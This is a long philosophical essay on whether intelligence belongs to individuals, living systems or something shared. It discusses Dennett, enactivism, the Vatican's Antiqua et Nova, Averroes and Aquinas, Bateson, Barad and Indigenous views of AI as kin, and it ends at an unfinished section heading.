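Daniel Dennett cared more about whether people can predict a system than about whether it impresses them. One could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents in the computer or working through the code, but it is usually much quicker to assume that the program wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will choose a good move. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. In his view, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts. Wheeler suggests that this makes belief response-dependent as well, because whether a system has beliefs then depends on whether people can predict it in this way.

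Dennett did not think this made beliefs imaginary. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he compared them to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not a physical part of the chair, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use in science. He thought centres of gravity should count as real because they are good abstractions for explaining and predicting things.

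His test for a real pattern relies on compression. Geometry Matters illustrates it with six pictures of a checkerboard, each 65 kilobytes before compression. The clean picture compresses to 1 kilobyte, because a computer can store a rule instead of every dot. With more random noise, the compressed size rises to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, and the last picture doesn't compress at all. A pattern is real if some description is shorter than a list of every dot, whether or not anybody ever finds that description. Beliefs and desires pass the test if they give a short description of a person that still predicts much of what she does.

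If predictive success is the test, intelligence therefore depends on a property of the system again. The pattern is in the system's behaviour even if everyone overlooks it, so it can't vanish when opinion changes. The reply also deals with ELIZA, because someone who assumes that the program understands grief will predict its next line badly, and someone using a list of its rules will do better.

However, the intentional stance applies very widely. We can predict a thermostat's behavior by assuming that it wants the room at 70 degrees and registers that the room is at 60. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) is willing to say that a thermostat has goals and representations in a broad sense, though perhaps not ordinary beliefs. Few people would call a thermostat intelligent, so a system can be predictable in this way without being very intelligent.

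The judgement also depends on what evidence the interpreter may use. Chalmers explains that Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs from behaviour alone, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. Davidson's interpreter could not tell Block's machine from a real conversationalist, but Lewis's interpreter could find its lookup table. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise consider a language model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

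### Testing language models for beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on this idea. They gave nine language models up to 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 separate questions, some about how probable the answer was and others about what to decide, such as whether to test the patient.

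They then tried to explain all 16 replies with a single number between 0 and 1, representing how strongly the model believed the answer was yes. Their statistical model required that a higher number make a "yes" decision more likely, because without such a limit one number could encode almost any behaviour. They estimated the number from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

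Some of the questions described the same decision in different words. An instruction to act if the probability is above one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, because the bet's expected gain at a probability of one third is 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the question was about a bet, while the strongest models were largely consistent.

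The results support attributing beliefs in Dennett's sense to the best models, at least for single decisions with two possible answers. They don't show that a model has anything more, because a spreadsheet that calculated one risk score and used it to answer all 16 questions would also do perfectly. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take a related sceptical view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

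It is also unclear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times before giving a probability. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so a belief might belong to a model in one conversation and not to the model in general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also uses Dennett's test, and warns that language models can be much harder to interpret than people or animals, because a change of context easily alters what the models seem to believe, and they readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

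### The social setting

Weizenbaum thought intelligence depends on a setting, but he did not conclude from ELIZA that it is whatever people see in a machine. Clocksin (2003), in *Artificial intelligence and the future*, starts from Weizenbaum's observation that intelligence shows itself only relative to particular social and cultural contexts. On a modest reading, this is about the evidence for intelligence. A naval examiner who tested Micronesian navigators with charts and compasses would probably miss their skill, but they would still have it.

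Clocksin makes the stronger claim that an agent constructs its intelligence through continual engagement with a social group. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a problem-solving capacity that a mind brings with it. In his account, the agent becomes who it is by taking up positions in conversations and stories, and solving problems to reach a goal is only a special case of this. On this view, other people do more than judge the agent, because their responses help to form it.

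This account fits how children grow up better than it fits adults who have already learnt to think. A castaway can work out how to catch fish with nobody to talk to or to judge her. Clocksin could reply that she learnt to reason among other people and still thinks in their language. But that would show only that other people helped cause her intelligence, while his stronger claim is that they are part of what it consists in.

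## The view that intelligence is a relation only living beings can have

Enactivists hold that cognition grows out of the activity by which a living thing keeps itself alive. A castaway has nobody to judge her intelligence, but she still has problems to solve because she will die without fish and fresh water. If she could live forever without food or shelter, she would have far fewer problems. On this view, a machine with nothing to lose has no problems of its own, even if it can solve many of ours.

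The idea goes back to the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s coined the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what a living cell does. A cell constantly breaks down and its own chemistry rebuilds it, including the membrane that holds the chemistry together. A car doesn't make its own parts, and it stays intact when its engine is off, but a cell soon falls apart if its chemistry stops. Enactivists call this condition *precariousness*.

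### A bacterium and its sugar

Some bacteria can swim towards sugar, although they are too small to tell directly which way it lies. *E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. It compares the sugar concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it tumbles less often, so its longest runs tend to take it towards more sugar.

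Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, treat the bacterium as a model case of an agent because it meets three conditions:

1. *Individuality*: it produces itself and keeps itself distinct from its surroundings.
2. *Normativity*: what it needs in order to keep going sets a standard, by which nutrients are good and poisons are bad.
3. *Interactional asymmetry*: it regulates its dealings with its surroundings by that standard, so it is the source of what it does. Reaching for a bicycle is an action in this sense, but being blown into one by the wind is not.

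In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson points out that sugar exists whether or not bacteria do, but that it is food for them only because they can metabolize it. Being food is therefore a relational property, like being an uncle. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for dealing with the world in terms of what matters to one's own survival or way of life.

This makes intelligence relational in a different way from Barack and Jaegle's thesis, which expands the thing that has intelligence to include a notebook or a street grid. Enactivists can treat the sugar as separate from the bacterium and say that sense-making happens between the two. The relation is one-sided because the bacterium needs the sugar, which has no needs of its own.

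Self-production alone doesn't explain why one state is better than another for a living thing, since a cell either keeps itself going or it doesn't. In 2005 the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, an organism's ability to register that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. For example, the castaway goes fishing when she is hungry, well before she is about to starve.

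In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly use, and that mutants unable to digest a sugar may still swim towards it. The steering mechanism evidently responds to chemicals whether or not they benefit the bacterium, which complicates the example. An enactivist can reply that this is why the behaviour counts as a mistake: the bacterium is using energy it needs on something useless to it. But the mistake can also be explained by evolution. The mechanism evolved because it led the bacterium's ancestors to food, and here it fails to do so. On that explanation, the standard comes from the mechanism's history, and a machine's training might supply a standard in a similar way.

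### What a language model has to lose

*What Is Intelligence?* (Nautilus, 2025) reports that Thompson applied this view to AI at a meeting in Tuscany. He said that living intelligence is less about solving problems than about defining them, and that living things have problems because they need to keep living. Nothing matters to an AI, he argued, because it isn't built out of the consequences of its own actions. He found it "insulting to parrots" to call language models "stochastic parrots", a term critics often use to mean that the models only repeat likely sequences of words.

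Barandiaran and Almendros check language models against their three conditions. A model fails the first because it doesn't produce itself. It fails the second because its standard comes from outside, from developers who choose the *loss function*, the measure of error that training reduces. It partly fails the third because it generally waits for a prompt. They call the result a "library-that-talks". Its sentences are structured like purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the text it learnt from, but the model has no purpose in producing them. They still warn that people who dismiss the models as stupid machines will underestimate how much the models can change human life.

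Thompson's reason needs revising, because the consequences of a reasoning model's actions do help to build it. When developers train the model with reinforcement learning, its answers determine how its internal numbers change. The better argument is that the developers decide which answers are rewarded, and that a model which gets no reward doesn't disintegrate. Its numbers can be stored on a disk for years. The third condition is the easiest to engineer, since a harness can start a model every hour without anyone typing a prompt.

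An earlier argument by Birhane and McGann (2024) is that sensational claims about language models assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture all of it. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, objected that he didn't know anyone who believed either. Even if he is right, the argument from precariousness holds, because a model that had captured every sentence ever spoken would still have nothing to lose.

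In what enactivists call *participatory sense-making*, people create meaning together in an exchange that develops a dynamic of its own. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) argues that a person and a language model can't do this in the strict sense, because it takes at least two autonomous agents. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get bored, or worry, or try to change how you see it without hurting you. A chatbot can keep the same tone throughout. It may contradict a user who thinks the earth is flat, but it has nothing at stake and no needs for the user to take into account. Cuffari and colleagues call these exchanges *susceptive sense-making*, in which the lack of friction leaves the user to do more of the work of making meaning.

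*Measuring the Machine* (2026) draws on the same tradition but counts a model as taking part in making meaning with the user, even though it accepts that the model has no intentions of its own. Both works could describe a particular chat in the same way, so they disagree largely about whether taking part requires having something at stake.

### Competence without a life

Enactivists could once argue more simply that machines couldn't hold a sensible conversation. According to *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser wrote in 2024 that no AI system came close to realising relevance, which roughly means picking out what matters in a situation. Much of this position's persuasiveness came from the past failures of AI, and language models have now largely overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge in practice.

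The paper therefore argues that enactivists must accept either that language models make sense of things without being alive, or that something can use language this well without making sense of anything. It recommends the first option and treats the models as a new, non-biological type of sense-maker with a technological body. It objects to the second because, if competence is possible without sense-making, it is harder to maintain that human thinking is bound up with lived experience.

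The second answer seems to require enactivists to give up less. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, but that doesn't make flapping irrelevant to how birds fly. Similarly, people may learn to talk by living among things that matter to them, while machines learn by another route. Enactivists do have to give up the claim that the human route is the only one, and they can no longer infer from a good conversation that there is a living perspective behind it. They can still deny that a model understands what it writes, but they can't use bad answers as their main evidence.

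### The Vatican and the whole person

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on human and artificial intelligence from two Vatican departments, reaches a similar conclusion about machines from a very different starting point. It describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person, whereas AI researchers define intelligence by its function, as the ability to produce suitable responses by whatever means. According to the note, human intelligence is embodied because it develops through sensations, emotions and experiences such as illness or reconciliation, and relational because people learn with and through others. The note follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, from *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgement. It holds that AI can perform tasks in sophisticated ways but cannot think, and that AI is a product of human intelligence,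 not an artificial form of it.

The Vatican and the enactivists agree that chatbots lack intelligence, but they draw the important boundary in different places. Enactivists draw it between living things, including bacteria, and everything else. For the Vatican, the capacity for abstract knowledge sets people apart from other animals, and the human soul transcends the material world, even though it doesn't normally know anything without the body. A robot that maintained itself might satisfy an enactivist, but it would lack what the Vatican thinks is special about people. In the Vatican's account, intelligence is relational in that people exercise it together, but it is still a faculty that each person has individually.

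Some of the note's reasons don't depend on theology. It contrasts human learning with that of AI, which it says lacks a physical body. That is true of a chatbot, but engineers also use the technology behind language models to control robots, which do have bodies. The note also warns that if we equate human intelligence with AI, we may come to value people for the work they can do, even though an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else. This is a good reason not to measure people's worth by their intelligence, but someone could accept it and still call a machine intelligent.

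Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers.

### Why self-maintenance, and why biology?

*Functionalists* define a mental state by how it responds to inputs, affects other states and leads to behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a person who reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep the rain off, and takes one. A language model can draw the same inference, and they accept that a functionalist will find it hard to deny that the model is an agent.

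A functionalist may ask why self-maintenance has to be biological. Enactivists can answer that it doesn't, since none of the three conditions mentions carbon or cells. It is harder to explain why intelligence should need self-maintenance at all. A mathematician who spends years on prime numbers isn't doing it to stay alive. Enactivists usually reply that people also maintain habits, relationships and ways of life, which have their own standards. But Kartasheva, in *Scaling Up Sense-Making in Enactive Cognitive Science*, observes that extending the concept of sense-making from biology to language and the meaning of life has fragmented the theory and left it unclear where interactions between people and AI fit. If the mathematician got her standards from a practice she learnt, an enactivist has to explain why a machine trained in the same practice can't get them too. One possible answer is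 that she cares whether her proof is right and a machine doesn't, but a functionalist will ask what caring consists of.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a computer scientist at Google, goes further and treats life itself as computation. He has also argued, with co-authors, that human intelligence is already collective. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), a book that shares its title with the Nautilus article, he claims that "everything alive is a computer". He means that replication and evolution, the processes that make life possible, are computational, not that living things are digital computers.

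In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need in order to build a copy of itself. It needs a set of instructions, which it first follows to build the new machine and then copies so that the new machine has a set too. Cells use DNA in both ways, although nobody knew its structure at the time. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, Agüera y Arcas describes how a simulated machine of this type finally copied itself in 1994.

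His team at Google has since tested whether such copying can start by itself. The experiments begin with many short strings of random data, some of which happens to work as instructions. The computer repeatedly joins two strings, runs them as a program and separates them again. Eventually, strings that copy themselves appear and spread. According to Complexity Digest's *Computing, Life, and Intelligence* (2025), this digital life evolves through small replicators merging into bigger ones, rather than through the random mutation and selection that biologists usually describe.

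Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that he wasn't sure life and intelligence were different. Anything that copies itself in a changing world, especially among other living things, will do better if it can predict what happens next. He and Thompson therefore agree that intelligence belongs with life, but disagree about what life requires. The Los Angeles Review of Books summarizes his book as claiming that creating intelligence takes only the "right" code.

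That thesis doesn't follow from the claim that living things compute. Agüera y Arcas also needs the premise that the right computation is enough, whatever is running it. This is clearly true of addition, since a simulated addition is a real addition, but a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. Enactivists think a simulated cell is like the storm, because it maintains nothing and the computer running it depends on outside power and repairs. The Google experiments don't decide between these views. Everyone can agree that the strings copy themselves, but copying isn't the same as self-maintenance. A mule, for example, usually can't reproduce, but it maintains itself by finding food and avoiding danger.

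### A machine that would qualify

To meet the enactivist conditions, a machine would have to make or repair its own parts from materials around it, fall apart if it stopped doing so, and act to prevent that. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger does a little of this, but it can't replace a worn motor. If its battery runs flat, it will work again once someone recharges it, whereas an animal that has starved to death can't be revived. A program that earned money to pay for its own servers would come closer, since it would stop running if it went bankrupt. But people would still maintain the servers, and anyone with a backup could restart the program.

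Researchers have built or proposed several systems that meet part of the description. In 2014 Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot whose patterns of movement grew stronger with repetition and faded without it. This is a kind of self-maintenance, but of the habit rather than the robot. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials and having them regulate their own condition, so that the robots would have something to protect. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Hayles mentions "hybots", which join living bodies to robot mechanisms, though only the living part maintains itself.

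Of the candidates, a bacterium meets the conditions most clearly. In 2016 Craig Venter's research institute announced a cell that ran on a synthetic genome of 473 genes. It feeds, grows and divides. The researchers had to put the genome into an existing cell, however, so they redesigned a living thing rather than building one from scratch. The case still suggests that an enactivist can accept a manufactured origin, since this bacterium has as much to lose as any other. It is also far less capable than a chatbot, so even if having something at stake is necessary for intelligence, it doesn't bring much ability with it.

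## The view that intelligence is a field that nobody owns

Some writers deny that intelligence belongs to separate things at all. They see it as more like daylight, which everyone sees by and nobody owns. People with views like this now sometimes call intelligence a field, but the most carefully argued version comes from the twelfth-century philosopher Ibn Rushd (known in Latin as Averroes), who held that all human beings share a single intellect.

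### One intellect for everyone

Averroes wanted to explain how two people can think the same thought. A teacher and a student may have seen different triangles and picture them differently, but when both understand that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, they understand the same truth about every triangle. Demir (2026) explains in *The Intelligible in Act and the Unity of Knowledge* that Averroes thought knowledge could be universal in this way only if what people understand exists in one intellect that they all share.

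Averroes builds on Aristotle's comparison between understanding and seeing. The senses take in particular triangles, and imagination and memory keep images of them, which medieval writers called *phantasms*. The *agent intellect* acts on these images as light acts on colours, and makes what they have in common understandable. The *material intellect* then receives the result, much as an eye receives colour. It is called material because it takes on forms as matter does, though it isn't a body. Avicenna, an earlier philosopher, had treated the intellect as a power of each person's soul. Averroes made both intellects separate from individuals, so a person has only the images. Richard Taylor describes the material intellect as a single *thesaurus*, or storehouse, of everything that people understand.

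Stephen Ogden, who defends Averroes in a recent book, considers two of Averroes's arguments the most significant. The Determinate Particular Argument is roughly that whatever a particular thing receives becomes particular too, so a mind that belonged to one person could think only of particular triangles, not of triangles in general. The Unity Argument, a version of which Averroes's Latin followers gave, starts from a thought that two people share. If you and I have separate thoughts of a triangle, something must make them both thoughts of the same thing. That common element can itself be understood. If we each have our own copy of it, the copies must also have something in common, and so on without end. A single intellect avoids this regress because there is only one thought.

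Thomas Aquinas (1270), in *De unitate intellectus contra Averroistas*, replied that the argument confuses the thing we understand with the means by which we understand it. Two people looking at a lighthouse both see the lighthouse itself, not the separate images in their eyes. In the same way, two people can understand what a stone is through separate forms in their minds. He added that the argument proves too much, because if the same thing couldn't be understood in two intellects, the only intellect in the universe would be God's.

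This reply to the regress seems right to me, though it assumes that things have natures that many minds can grasp. Someone who doubts that can still point to two calculators that show the same answer to a sum, £2,544.56, without sharing any circuits.

### The wall that is seen

Aquinas's main objection starts from a fact he thought nobody could deny, that "this singular man understands". We wouldn't be asking what intellect is if we didn't understand things ourselves. Averroes therefore has to explain how an act of the shared intellect can also be an act of Socrates. He answered that Socrates supplies the images, and that his imagination is joined to the shared intellect because the same form is present in both.

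Aquinas answered by comparing Socrates to a painted wall. The form of the wall's colour is also in the eye of whoever looks at it, but this connection only lets the viewer see the wall and doesn't give the wall sight. Similarly, if Socrates merely supplies images to a separate intellect, that intellect understands his images and Socrates understands nothing.

Others defended the doctrine by saying that the intellect moves a person's body as a sailor moves a ship. Aquinas replied that the sailor's understanding belongs to the sailor alone, not to the whole made up of sailor and ship. A part's act counts as the whole's only when the whole is a single being. The Church sided with Aquinas. The Bishop of Paris condemned the doctrine in 1270, according to the encyclopedia article *Intellect, Unity of*, and again in 1277.

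Aquinas's objection is less decisive than it looks. Demir, following Taylor, points out that Aquinas assumes that genuine understanding requires the understood form to be in the individual's soul, which Averroes denies. Demir also reports Deborah Black's view that Aquinas and Averroes really disagree about what counts as the bearer of an act of understanding. History of Philosophy Without Any Gaps' *Single Minded* adds that Averroes could explain why a person's thinking feels like their own by saying that the universal intellect is using images in that person's brain. For Averroes, sensation, imagination and memory remain entirely individual.

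That explains why I experience my thoughts and not yours, but Aquinas asked what makes me the one who understands. Averroes can reply that a person takes part in understanding by preparing the images, and that nothing more is needed. He can even explain why one student grasps a proof and another doesn't, by saying that some people prepare their images better. But then the differences that psychologists measure with intelligence tests would be differences in individuals' imagination and memory. The shared intellect would explain what all the test-takers have in common, but not why some do better than others.

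Pasnau (2023) argues in *Ibn Rushd's Not-So-Crazy Theory of Understanding* that a mind could work as Averroes thought, though he doesn't argue that human minds do, because some of the assumptions behind the theory are no longer plausible. He also argues that ours probably will increasingly work that way as AI advances. For example, thousands of students can send their own questions about compound interest to the same language model, which uses one set of stored numbers to answer them all.

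Aquinas's example of the wall helps to test that case too. A student who copies out the model's answer contributes the question, as the wall contributes its colour, and may understand nothing. If she works through the answer until she can do the sum at a different interest rate, she understands it too, but by her own power. So the arrangement Pasnau expects could become common, and that would not make Averroes right about understanding.

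### What would vary from place to place?

In physics, a field assigns a value to every point in a region. A weather map that gives the temperature everywhere in Spain describes a field. The strength of gravity is also a field. It is about 9.8 metres per second squared at the earth's surface and about 8.7 at a height of 400 kilometres, and we can measure it at a point by dropping a weight there and timing its fall.

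If intelligence is a field, we should be able to say what quantity has a value at each point. A map could show the ability of whoever is standing at each point. This would be a field in the mathematical sense, like population density, but the ability would still belong to the people. A field would challenge the idea that people possess intelligence only if it had a value at a point before anyone arrived, as gravity does in an empty room, and affected whoever came in.

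We could look for such a difference by randomly assigning many students to different rooms and giving them the same exam. Students in some rooms would do better because those rooms were quieter or had calculators. If the same rooms still produced better results after we had accounted for every such cause, however often we changed the students, we would need another explanation. Nobody currently has a unit for this quantity or an instrument that detects it.

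Averroes held that there is literally one intellect, but his view doesn't need a field, because this intellect has no location and so there can't be more of it in Córdoba than in Paris. *Of God and His Creatures*, an annotated English version of Aquinas's *Summa contra gentiles*, quotes him as saying that the soul is most like light, which is divided when it falls on separate bodies, but this is a comparison.

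### The woodcutter's circuit

In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1972) denies that the mind is confined to the person, but he bases this on feedback loops rather than a shared intellect. His example is a man felling a tree with an axe. Each stroke depends on the shape of the cut left by the last one. Differences in the tree cause differences in the man's retina, then in his brain, his muscles and the movement of the axe, and finally in the tree again. Bateson calls this self-correcting process mental and attributes it to the whole circuit of tree, eyes, brain, muscles, axe and stroke. In his view, a Westerner who says "I cut down the tree" wrongly imagines a bounded self acting on a bounded object.

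Bateson defines the information that travels round the circuit as "a difference which makes a difference", and he holds that boundaries should not cut across its pathways. He asks whether a blind man's self begins at the tip of his stick, at the handle, or halfway up. He calls these questions nonsense because the stick is one of those pathways and the man is only a section of the circuit, so any line across the stick cuts off part of what determines how he walks.

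Unlike a field, Bateson's circuit runs along a path and stops working if someone breaks it. That makes his claim easier to test, because an experimenter can blindfold the woodcutter and see whether his strokes still correct themselves. But this tests only for self-correction, and Bateson's standard for mind is low enough that a steam engine with a governor shows some mental characteristics, so having mind in his sense doesn't imply understanding.

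An individualist will say that the parts of the circuit have unequal roles. Only the man can leave and start a new circuit by felling another tree. He also sets the standard by which a stroke is too high or too shallow, since the tree has no preference about how it falls. In Aquinas's terms, man, axe and tree look more like a sailor and a ship than a single being.

Bateson can reply that the loop unites them, and he doesn't have to deny that the woodcutter thinks. He says there is also mind in the circuits that are complete within the brain or within the body. "This man understands" can therefore be true of the smaller circuit while the larger one corrects the strokes. The reply answers Aquinas, but it also concedes most of the individualist's position.

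The same rule led Bateson to deny that a computer thinks. A computer with a thermometer and a fan has a complete circuit for controlling its own temperature, so in that respect it shows mental characteristics. But he held that its main work, turning inputs into outputs, is only an arc of a larger circuit, like the stretch from the woodcutter's eyes to his muscles. The larger circuit "always includes a man and an environment", and it is this whole circuit that works by trial and error and can be creative.

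This was a fair description of computers in 1971, when Bateson published the essay. Today a language model in a harness can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again many times before anyone looks at the result. That loop includes an environment, but a person's only role is to set the task. By Bateson's rule the loop shows mental characteristics, so his verdict on computers depended on how people used them at the time. Bateson also thought that no part of a mind could govern the rest without being governed in turn, and this would still be true of such a system.

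### Intelligence that is not yours or mine

The physicist David Bohm and the Indian-born teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti meant their claim more literally than Bateson. They distinguished intelligence from thought, which they saw as memory at work, carrying a person's habits and fears. Intelligence, for them, is the fresh perception that an old way of thinking doesn't fit. For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother for years may suddenly see that he is the one keeping the quarrel going. Krishnamurti taught that this intelligence is not personal, even though the memories behind the quarrel are the man's own. In *Wholeness and the Implicate Order*, Bohm traced intelligence to the unbroken movement from which he thought all matter unfolds.

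The example shows that an insight can break with a person's past, but not that it comes from outside him. If this intelligence is everywhere, we need to know why it reached one brother and not the other, which is Aquinas's objection again. Bohm and Krishnamurti can answer that it acts only when thought falls quiet, and that the first brother was paying attention. But then the brothers differ in their attention, which belongs to each of them individually.

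Bohm also proposed a version of quantum mechanics in which a wave guides particles, and he compared a guided particle to a ship steered by radio signals. This wave is the closest any of these writers comes to a field in the physicist's sense. But with more than one particle, the wave has a value for each arrangement of all the particles, not for each point in ordinary space. Bohm's version also makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics in ordinary experiments, so the success of those predictions is no evidence that the wave carries intelligence.

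Karen Barad, a philosopher who trained as a physicist, draws a different lesson from quantum mechanics. In *Meeting the Universe Halfway*, Barad follows Niels Bohr in holding that an experiment doesn't simply reveal what a particle was like beforehand. Light behaves like a wave with one arrangement of slits and detectors, and like a stream of particles with another. Barad concludes that separate things with definite properties emerge from such encounters, and calls this *intra-action* because "interaction" suggests that the things were there first. On this view, agency happens in the encounter and doesn't belong to anyone.

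In the exam hall, this would mean that "the student's ability" doesn't exist until the rules, the question paper and the ban on phones have separated her from everything else. There is some truth in that, since an exam that allows calculators measures something different from one that doesn't. But a quantum experiment is weak evidence about students. The same student takes her knowledge from the hall to the bank, and if each encounter produces its own participants, Barad has to explain why they are so alike. Barad can say that bodies, habits and records are enacted again and again in much the same way, though an individualist would call that a complicated description of a person who stays the same.

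Aquinas would raise the related objection that we can say this person thinks only if there is a person to say it of. Barad doesn't deny that there are persons, only that they come before their relations, so the objection damages Barad's view less than Averroes's. Barad's claim is about how boundaries arise, so it doesn't require a field of intelligence spread through space.

### Many intelligences, and fields of attention

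The writer and artist James Bridle is sometimes grouped with these thinkers, but Bridle's claim is easier to accept. In Literary Hub's *James Bridle Considers the Possibilities of Ecological AI*, Bridle complains that people define intelligence with changing lists of qualities, such as planning, using tools and imagining what might have happened. The lists have in common only that humans do the things on them. Bridle thinks that defining intelligence this way has made it harder to recognise in other beings and has shaped every attempt to build it in machines.

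Gibbons, for example, used to do badly in tests that required them to pull in food with a string lying on the floor. In 1967 the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, which suits the hands of an animal that lives in trees, and the gibbons solved the problem. The earlier tests had measured how well gibbons could use a tool laid out for animals with different hands.

Bridle overstates how human-centred definitions of intelligence are, since Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention people and Coelho Mollo's four features don't favour any species. Even if there are many kinds of intelligence, each can have its own bearer. The gibbon that pulls the string solves the problem itself, so Aquinas's objection doesn't apply.

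The Nigerian-born philosopher and poet Báyò Akómoláfé uses the word "field" when he talks about attention. In *Radical Non-Completion with Báyò Akómoláfé*, a conversation on the podcast Becoming the People, he says that we don't really "pay" attention, because we are already in fields of attention that work "almost like gravity". He describes a woman who put forward an idea from her own research. A white man sitting next to her repeated it, and everyone addressed their questions to him, because he had a PhD and she didn't.

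The word "almost" marks this as an image, but the effect it describes can be measured. A researcher could count the questions each speaker gets, or time how long people look at them, and see what changes when the speakers swap seats. If the questions followed the man to his new chair, the pull would come from what the audience believed about him and not from a place in the room. This could happen without the listeners choosing to ignore her, since many people with the same habit can produce a pattern that none of them intended.

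Akómoláfé applies the same thought to authorship. He laments that ChatGPT's users now scatter the dash he considered his trademark, but says the deeper loss is realising that he was never the sole author of anything, since the world had always contributed. He suspects that our sense of directing our own actions is a story we tell after the fact. As evidence, he cites bacteria that affect how sociable we are and a claim that the texture of a table can determine a criminal sentence. The best-known experiments on the bacterium he names used mice, and the claim about tables goes well beyond what laboratory studies of touch and judgement could establish. Even if both claims were true of people, they would show only that many things influence what we think, which leaves open who does the thinking.

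He also objects to the name "artificial intelligence", because it presents us as the natural intelligence and the machine as a dead thing to which we lend some of ours. He compares researchers, who change their standards whenever a machine meets them, to the Europeans who once kept changing theirs to deny that Black people were fully human. That history is a good reason to distrust standards that change whenever someone meets them. But Black people had the capacities in question all along, and the tests were a pretext. When people gave up chess as a test of thinking because a program could play it, they may have been learning that it was a poor test.

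His two claims about AI are also in tension. If nobody is the author of what they write, a language model isn't either, so the argument lowers the status of humans without raising that of the machine. He could accept this and say that people and machines both take part in something larger. That would bring him close to Averroes, and he would have to explain what makes a particular sentence his mother's, his or ChatGPT's.

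### Machines as relatives

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, proposed "extended intelligence" in a manifesto some years before Barack and Jaegle used the phrase. In *Making Kin with the Machines*, four Indigenous writers and artists (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) responded that his proposal was too narrow because it still put human flourishing at the centre. They suggested a wider circle of relationships that includes animals, stones and computer programs. They stressed that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing and that none of them speaks for their community.

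In the Hawaiian section, Noelani Arista calls AI *ʻĀIna*, a play on *ʻāina*, the land that feeds people, and asks whether a relationship with it is *pono*, or balanced and beneficial to both sides. Archer Pechawis, writing as a Plains Cree person, explains that Cree sorts things into animate and inanimate, and that the categories can shift, so that some toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. When he asked Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, whether AIs could be kin, Goulet began by working out how to address them. A younger AI would be *nisîmis*, my younger brother or sister. He would accept an AI into his own circle with a proviso, explaining that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

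Suzanne Kite, who writes from Lakota tradition, holds that spirits come from elsewhere and that people can't create them. A machine might therefore already contain spirits that its makers didn't put there. She recalls her grandfather saying that the stones in his hand would speak through him. She argues that because computers are made of minerals, a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines.

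The essay also quotes the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, who compares the human brain to a station on the radio dial, deaf to the other stations, while animals, rocks and trees broadcast across the whole spectrum. In this image the broadcasts come from many separate beings, so although radio waves are a field, the comparison does not suggest a single intelligence without an owner. When Kite speaks of stones that know things, she appears to mean it literally, which would make the knowledge the stones' own.

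Aquinas's objection therefore doesn't apply. A younger sister is a particular individual, and kinship is a relation between at least two individuals that doesn't depend on their intelligence. Kite says she isn't arguing about which things display enough intelligence to deserve relationships, because the question becomes irrelevant from a Lakota standpoint. The essay as a whole says that machines were still far from being intelligent in the full sense. It is about how to treat them, and someone could accept its answer while holding any of the other views about where intelligence lies.

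The strongest objections came at a dinner for mostly Native friends, where Pechawis proposed accepting AIs as kin and was surprised by how fiercely some guests opposed it. One later wrote to him that AI had already been advanced as an exploitative, capitalist technology. Pechawis took the worry seriously. He fears a machine that turns on humanity less than he fears powerful machines that serve governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. Reciprocity, which all three traditions in the essay prize, poses another difficulty. A family that welcomes a commercial chatbot as a younger brother takes on obligations to it, but the company that runs the chatbot has made no such promise and can switch it off.

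## How much of a performance belongs to the individual

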